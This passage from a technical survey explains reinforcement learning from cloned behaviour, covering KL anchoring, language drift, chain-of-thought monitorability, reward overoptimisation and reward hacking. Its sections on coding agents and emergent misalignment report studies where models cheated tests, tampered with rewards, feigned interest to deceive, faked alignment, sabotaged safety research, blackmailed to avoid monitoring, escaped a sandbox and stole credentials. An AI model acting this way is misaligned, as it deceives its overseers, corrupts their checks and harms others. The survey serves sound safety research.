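Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, studied how much human data such a penalty needs. They used scenes from a large set of traffic recordings by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. A car earned 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward did not cover yielding, following distance or speed.

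They first cloned a chosen amount of human driving and froze the result as an *anchor*. Then they trained a separate policy in self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with a KL penalty for departing from the anchor in the states the policy visited. Because this policy started from scratch, the experiment tests the anchor and provides no evidence on whether a cloned start would have preserved human habits.

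In tests among replayed human traffic, the results were:

| Human driving in the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

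The at-fault column excludes collisions that the tested car did not cause, such as when a replayed car hits it from behind. Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The overall success rate hardly changed, partly because the anchored policy left the road more often.

The collisions that remained with anchoring were less violent. Among the unanchored policy's at-fault collisions, 23.3 percent changed a car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0 percent for an anchored policy. The 2.0 percent is about one collision, but the difference is large. In the videos that Cornelisse and colleagues examined, the anchored cars also kept greater distances, yielded at intersections and avoided cutting in.

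Much of the difference is in speed. The unanchored policy finished its journeys in an average of 38 steps of a tenth of a second each, compared with 64 for the anchored policy. Nobody had asked for speed, but training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A destination reached after 38 steps is worth $0.99^{38}=0.68$, and one reached after 64 steps only 0.53. If a collision carries a penalty of 1 and ends the journey, hurrying gives a higher expected return under these figures even if it adds 9 percentage points to the risk of a collision. The discount consistently favors faster driving, though designers seldom think of this standard setting as an instruction about driving style.

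In replayed traffic, the 30-minute clone reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road only 37 percent of the time. It could still guide the trained policy towards human habits, presumably because the reward corrected the clone's worst mistakes while the penalty affected choices that the reward left open.

All these tests used simulated partners, and replayed cars cannot respond to a rude manoeuvre. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent. How well these policies would interact with people on a real road is unknown.

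### How dialogue agents lost their English

Researchers met the same problem earlier in language. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. They wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the team trained them further, using the value of the items they obtained as the reward.

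When both agents in a conversation learned from reward, their messages diverged from human language, because an odd phrase doesn't lower the reward if the partner learns to respond to it. Lewis and colleagues therefore kept one agent fixed as the imitation-learned policy and made a supervised update on human conversations after every four reward updates. The agent trained this way still wrote in recognisable English. Its *perplexity* on human messages, which measures how poorly it predicts each next word, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

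The trained agent's negotiating habits changed more. Against the frozen clone, it averaged 7.1 points out of 10, compared with 5.4 for an untrained clone in the same position. Against people, it averaged 4.3, below the clone's 4.7, because 67.3 percent of its conversations ended in agreement, compared with 76.5 percent of the clone's. When it reached a deal with a person, it earned slightly more than the clone. People could walk away from a tough bargainer, but the clone seldom did. Lewis and colleagues also found a model that feigned interest in a worthless item so that it could concede it later. The reward gave no points for honesty, although the people in the training data had generally been honest.

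*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured the loss of English more precisely. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both were first trained on human translations. The first network was then trained with a reward based on the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, while the second continued with supervised training. The reward did not directly measure the quality of the intermediate English.

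The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training after the cloned start | French to German | French to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| German translator only | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both, reward for German only | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Both, with a reward for plausible English | 27.7 | 25.1 |
| Both, with rewards for plausible English and for matching a picture | 27.9 | 26.2 |

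The German score rose by 8 points, while the English score fell by more than half. Training only the German translator raised the German score by 6 points, so most of the improvement did not require the loss in English. The first network also tended to repeat one token indefinitely because nothing rewarded it for stopping, so Lee and colleagues had to limit the length of its messages.

Rewarding English that a separate language model scored as plausible restored most of the lost quality, but a fluent sentence can still mean the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues give the example of two agents that could use a grammatical sentence about democracy to mean two elephants and a lion. A further reward for English that matched a picture of the scene tied the words to their meaning. Both additions also improved the German, probably by narrowing the search to messages that the second network already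 understood.

### Does a model's reasoning stay readable?

Current language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When the reward checks only the answer, writing these steps readably is another inherited habit. People who supervise a model may depend on this habit because they check the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, argues that reasoning could become less readable as developers put more computation into this kind of training.

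Some models write strangely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was not fine-tuned on example answers, mixed languages in its reasoning. OpenAI's o3 produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter in the forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* interprets the o3 phrase as language drift, because an efficient private code would be unlikely to repeat the same word. That is a reasonable guess, but the phrase alone is not enough evidence to tell whether it is right.

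By contrast, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reward training on problems with checkable answers increased monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing, in a model with 1.5 billion weights. But longer responses during training reduced monitorability in most subjects. In mathematics, monitorability was 0.45 and 0.41 after training on easier sets of problems, but only 0.06 after training on problems that the model usually got wrong.

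These findings are compatible because monitorability and readability are different properties. A model can write fluent reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Rewarding correct answers may encourage reasoning that the answer depends on, since such reasoning helps the model answer correctly, but it provides no comparable incentive to keep the wording natural. Similarly, the drifted English in the translation experiment conveyed more to the German translator and less to a person.

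Developers can also train directly for a property that the reward leaves out. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less informative, this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose reasoning had not been degraded in this way. Reasoning can be informative about the output without being in English, so developers might still need to protect readability separately.

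### Is a cloned start enough?

The two most direct tests suggest that starting from human behaviour is not enough to preserve it. DNVI and the French-to-English translator both started there, trained without a restraint to keep them close to it, and moved far away. The negotiating agents did the same when both of them learned. In all three cases, the agents' partners were also learning or were copies of the agents, so they could adapt to a strange habit instead of penalising it.

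When the policy trains with fixed partners or is scored by an automatic check, starting from imitation may preserve more of the demonstrated habits, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the model's existing behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how this tendency affects abilities, not habits such as tone, but it should also slow drift in habits. It cannot prevent drift over a long training run if some other behaviour has even a small advantage.

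Designers who want a habit to last therefore need something in training that continues to favor it. They can reward the habit directly, but only if they have noticed it. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, an earlier self-play driving system called GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms to drive naturally. Designers can also train the agent among people or replays of people. Cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly in replayed traffic had at-fault collision rates of 0.2 to 0.3 percent in that traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2 percent among copies of themselves. Penalizing the agent for departing from a clone of the demonstrators protects habits that nobody has listed, but also preserves the demonstrators' mistakes.

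## What happens when the reward is wrong?

Unlike drift, which leaves the score unchanged, *reward hacking* raises it. The policy earns more proxy reward in ways that fail to serve the designers' aims or even harm them, so further training makes the problem worse. Designers often have good reason to trust a proxy at first, because it has matched their aims on ordinary behaviour, such as the clone's. Reward training then moves the policy away from that behaviour and towards whatever scores highest.

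Suppose a camera scores the laundry robot from 0 to 10 on how tidy the table looks after each attempt. The owner cares about the shirt and would score the same attempts differently:

| How the attempt ends | Clone's probability | Camera's score | Owner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt left crumpled | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Rough fold | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| Neat fold | 29.8% | 8 | 8 |
| Neat on top, sleeves bunched underneath | 0.1% | 9 | 4 |
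| Shirt pushed off the table, out of view | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |

Over the clone's attempts, the camera's score and the owner's score have a correlation of 0.99. Anyone who watched 100 attempts would have an 82 percent chance of seeing neither bunched sleeves nor a missing shirt. But among the three outcomes with the highest camera scores, the correlation is −1, and the owner's score falls by four points for each point the camera's score rises.

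With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the clone's probability for each outcome by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A weaker penalty lets it pursue the score harder:

| Policy | KL from clone (nats) | Camera's average | Owner's average | Shirt off the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.1% |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.98 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.3% |
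| $\beta=1/3$ | 3.76 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 56% |
| $\beta=1/5$ | 6.72 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 98% |

Mild optimisation helps the owner because it mostly replaces crumpled or roughly folded shirts with neatly folded ones. Once most shirts are neatly folded, the policy can raise the camera's score further only by hiding sleeves or whole shirts.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this pattern. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the robot with $\beta=1/3$ is hacking but the robot with $\beta=1$ isn't, although it loses shirts over 20 times as often as the clone. The correlation only weakly constrains the true reward for behaviour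 that is rare under the base policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out, it doesn't constrain the true reward at all for states and actions that the base policy never visits.

### The overoptimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the study used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, were trained on those labels. The policies were first trained by supervised fine-tuning on the InstructGPT demonstrations, then with PPO on a proxy's score, in most runs without a KL penalty.

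The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ (no longer the strength of a penalty) reflects how quickly the proxy fails. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With $\alpha=1$, reducing $\beta$ from 0.40 to 0.35 roughly doubles the KL divergence at the peak, from 20 nats to 41. Larger proxy models had a lower $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so the policy could train on them for longer before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

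Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained, because random error in the proxy can't explain it. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the true reward grows more slowly than the proxy but never drops. With unfamiliar answers, the proxy can be wrong in a consistent direction. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

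The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods skip that model and train the policy directly on preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

The 2022 experiments gave no clear rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed:

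$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The spread of true rewards is $\sigma$, the permitted KL divergence is $K$, the number of comparisons is $M$, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The information in the comparisons limits how much a policy can gain, so once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further from its starting point only adds risk. Each additional comparison also helps less. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37 percent.

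In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion weights, the best gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues optimised by choosing among or reweighting a fixed policy's answers, so they haven't shown that the law holds when reward training changes the policy.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, cast doubt on choosing a reward model by its accuracy. Their judges were language models that compared two short stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories, but training policies with the direct judges gave the better peak result in 7 of 8 comparisons. Training with one reasoning judge gave a better policy when the judge was 79.2 percent accurate than after further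 training raised its accuracy to 82.3 percent.

Raychev and colleagues also found an effect of policy size that Gao and colleagues hadn't found in 2022. In the 2022 experiments, the gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the later experiments, under a reasoning judge, a policy with 8 billion weights peaked at around step 130, one with 4 billion at around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. The results don't strictly conflict, because the earlier study compared the KL divergence at which policies peaked and the later one compared the training step.

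The gold model in these writing experiments may also be unreliable. It was itself a direct judge, which may have biased it towards policies trained by direct judges. A different judge preferred those policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold model also rated one policy highly even though 94 percent of that policy's stories began with the same line.

### Coding agents that cheat their tests

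In programming tasks, the reward often depends on whether the model's code passes a set of tests. A model can pass without solving the problem by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack its reward. They taught models about reward hacks through either hints in the prompt or training on synthetic documents, such as invented articles, before reinforcement learning. The models trained on documents then had a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding transcripts. Both groups then used reinforcement learning to practise coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments that were vulnerable to the hacks. In unrelated tests, the models that learned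 to hack also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. This spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct is called *emergent misalignment*.

The most reliable countermeasure was *inoculation prompting*, where the training prompt describes hacking as acceptable. The model still hacks, but the bad behaviour spreads much less. A plausible reason is that breaking a rule teaches a model something general about how it behaves, whereas following an instruction doesn't.

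Two groups repeated the experiment with open models. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that hacking was the dependable way to pass. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it eventually did so nearly every time. As hacking increased, the models became more likely to blackmail someone to prevent monitoring, or to frame a colleague for a compliance violation. Models trained on a version with the loopholes closed did not become more likely to do these things, and inoculation prompting kept misalignment about as low as in models that never hacked.

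Before reward training, they also tried to inoculate the model with 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model's answers then favored hacking, even when challenged. But after reward training, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hacked but were not given the documents. A model's answers about hacking are therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from hacking.

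The other replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), had less clear results. It was done at the UK AI Security Institute with models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. Most settings produced hacking, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials, but its misalignment rate across all the tests was 12.8 percent, and the largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed when it learned to hack from hints. According to Jose and Stastny, this group also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Emergent misalignment is therefore a real effect whose size depends heavily on the model, and the evidence for inoculation prompting, its best-known remedy, is mixed outside Anthropic.

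In a larger experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. The model showed no sign of the research sabotage seen in 2025, and it appeared aligned where there was no clear grader, so ordinary alignment tests would probably miss the problem.

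The checkpoint from which this training started never made an unauthorised attack, so the behaviour arose during reward training. This comparison doesn't show whether the cause was the hackable environments or the amount of training. Jose and Stastny used patched environments to distinguish between the two, though on a much smaller scale. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor in recent real incidents, several of which they recreated in simulation. Anthropic reports in its own assessment of cybersecurity incidents that it could not identify a single root cause, and that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

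### Robots and cars

Many of the documented cases in robotics and driving come from simulators. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a few automated cars that help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The designers want short journeys, and average speed looks like a good proxy because faster traffic means shorter journeys under a common model of human driving. Cars optimised for average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, which falls as total commuting time rises, dropped from −2,280 to −57,380. Cars trained directly on the true reward reached −930.

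Robots often get their reward from a vision-language model that watches the attempt and judges whether it succeeded. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), such a model often reported success too early in a nut-assembly task, and the agent learned to collect reward from these false positives without ever completing the task. *VLAW* (2026) describes another over-optimistic judge and counts an attempt as a success only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives, but training still rewards a policy for finding those that remain. Human judges can make the same mistake. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier robot hand that was trained on human judgements and learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

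Adding more terms to the reward can open new loopholes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that rewarding them for mentioning certain keywords as evidence could create new shortcuts. Checking the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking.

Reward hacking can happen even when the clone is frozen, because choosing among its actions can exploit errors in the reward. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a frozen VLA generated several action chunks at a time, and a verifier predicted the result of each and picked the one that looked safest and most useful. In one example, as the number of chunks rose from 5 to 50, the chosen action's score from the verifier kept rising while its score in an accurate simulator fell.

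### Does a cloned start protect against hacking?

The policies in the 2022 experiments all started from supervised fine-tuning and still overoptimised, so starting from a clone does not reliably prevent overoptimisation. It can help by making exploits rare, but this protection weakens as training gets longer. If a clone produces an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts has less than a 10 percent chance of finding it, while a run of a million is almost certain to.

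Some models fail to find the exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its first attempts to produce hacking by reinforcement learning, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion weights, failed. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, both GPT-OSS models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but neither did when they had seen them described only in synthetic documents.

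A competent clone also makes a faulty success detector less harmful. Suppose the detector accepts every success but also 10 percent of failures. If the clone succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, about two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures, and training reinforces whatever they have in common. If the clone succeeds half the time, the share is only 9 percent. The early-game Minecraft model may have been protected in this way, since according to Dharna and colleagues it kept making real crafting tables instead of exploiting the recipe book.

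The starting model can also already know how to exploit the reward. Jose and Stastny provide the cleanest evidence, because they changed the starting model and kept the reward training the same. Training the starting model on their synthetic documents made hacking emerge faster and more reliably, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 updates. The documents both described the hacks and presented them approvingly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the description or the approval mattered more. In the UK experiments, the Olmo models learned to hack from documents alone, without hints in the prompt. Anthropic likewise found that fine-tuning on documents about reward hacking changed how often a model hacked, and most of the change came in the first 64 steps.

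Demonstrations can also contain hacks. A policy trained to imitate programmers who sometimes cheat their tests will sometimes cheat too, even before reinforcement learning begins. Inoculation works at this stage as well. When Anthropic trained a model on demonstrations of cheating, paired with prompts that asked for cheating, the model did not learn to hack.

Greater skill probably both helps and hurts. A skilled policy has more ways to earn reward without exploiting flaws in it, but the largest policy in the story-writing experiments was also the first to decline under a reasoning judge. Dharna and colleagues conclude from 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour that large pretrained models can "supercharge" the old failures, although anecdotes can't show how often this happens.

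A policy cloned from narrow, honest demonstrations probably has some protection against reward hacking, at least in short runs. A language model that has read widely about software, including how people cheat tests, starts much closer to the exploits. The rest of the training recipe also matters. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack. Its results suggest that a suitable recipe can delay the onset while the model still learns the task.

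### The villager under the leaves

An agent can also do harm that it isn't rewarded for. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent after it had been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. They placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and logs, and held it there with invisible blocks. In about 30 percent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which took around 20 punches.

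Jucys and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in an unfamiliar situation. It isn't reward hacking, because killing a villager earned the agent nothing and the punches wasted time. Designers can stop a hack by correcting the reward, but a penalty for hurting villagers would make little difference here unless the agent met villagers under leaves during training, and villagers seldom stand still there in normal play. When the researchers looked for a natural case, the agent sometimes attacked a villager, but the villager ran off and the agent stopped attacking.

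The label may be too strong. An agent with the intended goal, collecting wood, would also punch the villager if it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. In one recorded episode, the agent punched the villager for about three seconds, then looked up and chopped the real logs above. This behavior fits a recognition error at least as well as a wrong goal.

Either training stage could have caused the error. Cloning taught the agent what trees look like and how people chop them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for collecting logs quickly, which may have made it attack anything that resembled a trunk. In front of a real tree, the agent's probability of attacking is often above 99.99 percent. Jucys and colleagues studied only one checkpoint, from after both stages, so their results can't show which stage caused the error. They also got STEVE-1, an instruction-following agent built on the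 same models, to chop at village houses. This suggests that such mistakes are common in this family of agents, but doesn't show what causes them.

Running the clone in the same scene a few hundred times would help show whether the error came from cloning or from reward training. Each agent's rate of attacking the villager should be divided by its rate of attacking a real tree, because reward training may have made the agent chop more of everything. If the two ratios were similar, the error would probably come from cloning. A much higher ratio after reward training would suggest that reward training caused it.

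Jucys and colleagues also tried a simple fix, letting the agent attack only when its probability of attacking was above 99 percent. The agent left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through the grass.

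## Does a penalty for leaving the clone keep behaviour on course?

A KL penalty helped Diplodocus and the anchored driving policies keep human conventions, and a similar loss protected the NetHack agent's existing skills. In these cases, the penalty mostly had to stop the policy from drifting away from the clone. When the reward is wrong, the policy can score higher by moving away from the clone, so the penalty has to counteract the reward.

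### The best policy under a penalty

For a single decision with clone $\pi_0$ and reward $r(a)$, the penalised objective from the first section is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} .$$

The "action" can also be a language model's whole answer. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

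Taking logarithms gives $r(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+\beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and lowers $J$ otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the rule already used for the laundry robot and its camera.

Take a coding agent that can fix a bug in the ordinary way (reward 0.5), fix it carefully (0.6), or tamper with the tests so that they report full marks (1.0):

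| Policy | Ordinary fix | Careful fix | Exploit | KL from clone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 83.7% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 0.03 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% | 0.49 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 3.8% | 3.1% | 93.1% | 6.21 |

As with the camera, the exploit wins when the penalty is weak, becoming more common than the ordinary fix once $\beta$ falls below $0.5/\ln 900=0.073$. If the clone had used the exploit ten times less often, that threshold would be 0.055, only about a quarter lower. The penalty rules out an action at every positive $\beta$ only if the clone gives that action zero probability.

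The formula also explains why the penalty works well against drift. Two actions with equal rewards get the same factor, so the best policy keeps them in the clone's proportions. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) make this point in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* and test it on a toy problem with two separate groups of equally rewarded actions. GRPO kept using both groups at every positive penalty strength they tried.

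In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the clone as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior. In the coding example, the prior odds of the exploit against the ordinary fix are 1 to 900. At $\beta=0.1$, the evidence from the difference in reward multiplies those odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which makes them about 1 to 6. Halving $\beta$ squares that factor, and the odds become 24 to 1 in favour of the exploit.

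Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is undesirable even with a perfect reward, because people want varied text from a language model. On their reading, the penalty preserves the clone's variety. It doesn't check whether the reward is right, so a wrong reward produces a wrong posterior. They also concede that the theory helps little in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

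### When the clone only approximates the demonstrator

Designers trust the demonstrator, but the penalty measures the policy's distance from the clone. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that behaviour can go badly wrong when the clone differs from the demonstrator.

A demonstrator might never delete a customer's files, while its clone deletes them 0.5 percent of the time because the data didn't rule this out. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{clone})$, which cloning makes small, is only 0.005 nats. If the trained policy is identical to the clone, its divergence from the clone is 0, but $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$ is infinite because the trained policy sometimes does what the demonstrator never does. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which for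 ordinary distances ensures that two points close to a third are close to each other.

In an unfamiliar situation, the demonstrations don't determine what the demonstrator would do, so even a careful clone has to give some probability to every action it can't rule out. Reward training can then amplify whichever of these actions scores well.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised clone that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, a method called Solomonoff induction. A hypothesis that takes $n$ bits to write as a program starts with weight $2^{-n}$, so simple hypotheses count for more. The proof has three steps:

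1. For every hypothesis there is a variant that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens and then maximises reward. Writing the variant takes $\Delta$ extra bits, to describe $E$, the reward and a few other things.
2. If $E$ has never happened, the hypothesis and its variant have made the same predictions so far. The demonstrations therefore cannot have changed their relative weight, and the variant still has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
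3. When $E$ first happens, the clone gives at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to reward-maximising behaviour. A policy that switches to this behaviour is at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, from the clone over the whole remainder of its life.

The theorem shows that whenever a simple event happens for the first time, some policy with nearly the highest possible reward lies within a modest total KL of the clone. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the agent could switch to such a policy using 14 nats of KL and then pursue reward indefinitely. The bound doesn't depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved, how much they demonstrated, or how long the agent acts. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. An agent could imitate the clone until such an event and use its KL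 allowance afterwards.

The theorem assumes an ideal clone that uses Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. A neural network may give these switching policies much less probability than the ideal clone would. The extra bits include a term that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far. This term is hard to interpret and might not be short. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and an agent would have to be capable enough to find it. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, for example if the surest way to get a high score is to seize control of the scoring.

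KL may still be a good choice among measures of distance, despite the proof. Cohen and colleagues show that it would be worse to limit total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the clone is perfect. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the new policy from taking actions to which the clone gives zero probability.

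### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The clone was Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. The same model wrote the student's lines. A classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

The team limited the total KL divergence for an episode to 10 or 20 nats. They had first tried an ordinary penalty on each token, but it was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed a weak penalty, while a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all.

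With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave the empty reply a neutral 0.5. Silent turns are short, so many fit into an episode, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it used almost all its allowance to move towards silence and succeeded part of the time.

Most of the divergence from the clone came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, the clone itself predicts another empty turn, so staying silent added very little divergence. When the team doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total limit, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often and the 20-nat teacher more often. The change halved the average divergence per token but didn't make the behaviour more normal.

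GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the unoptimised teacher to the teacher with a 10-nat limit in 84.7 percent of comparisons, and to the teacher with a 20-nat limit in 88.7 percent. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 82.3 percent, so the tighter limit did help.

If the clone behaves a certain way in one episode in 22,000, a policy that always behaves that way is 10 nats from the clone. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a shy student with silence. If they are right, the trained policy moved further from human behaviour than from the clone. Their doubt is plausible, but they didn't measure how often real teachers respond this way.

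The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that reward training can incur a penalty once, for starting a simple, unusual pattern, and then continue the pattern with little further penalty. It doesn't show that maximising reward is itself a simple pattern, as the theorem requires, because silence would be simple whatever the reward was. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The limits were fairly loose too, since 20 nats is enough for behaviour that the clone shows once in 485 million episodes.

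### Reward errors with heavy tails

A policy can behave like the clone on nearly every attempt and still have a very different average reward if a few attempts are mistakenly given enormous scores. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out when this makes a KL penalty ineffective.

Their argument depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly very high rewards become rare under the clone. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose training raises the chance of a reward above $t$ to $10/t$ and otherwise leaves the clone alone. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The cost in KL depends on whether the clone's own chance of exceeding $t$ was $t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, or $e^{-t}$, a light one:

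| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
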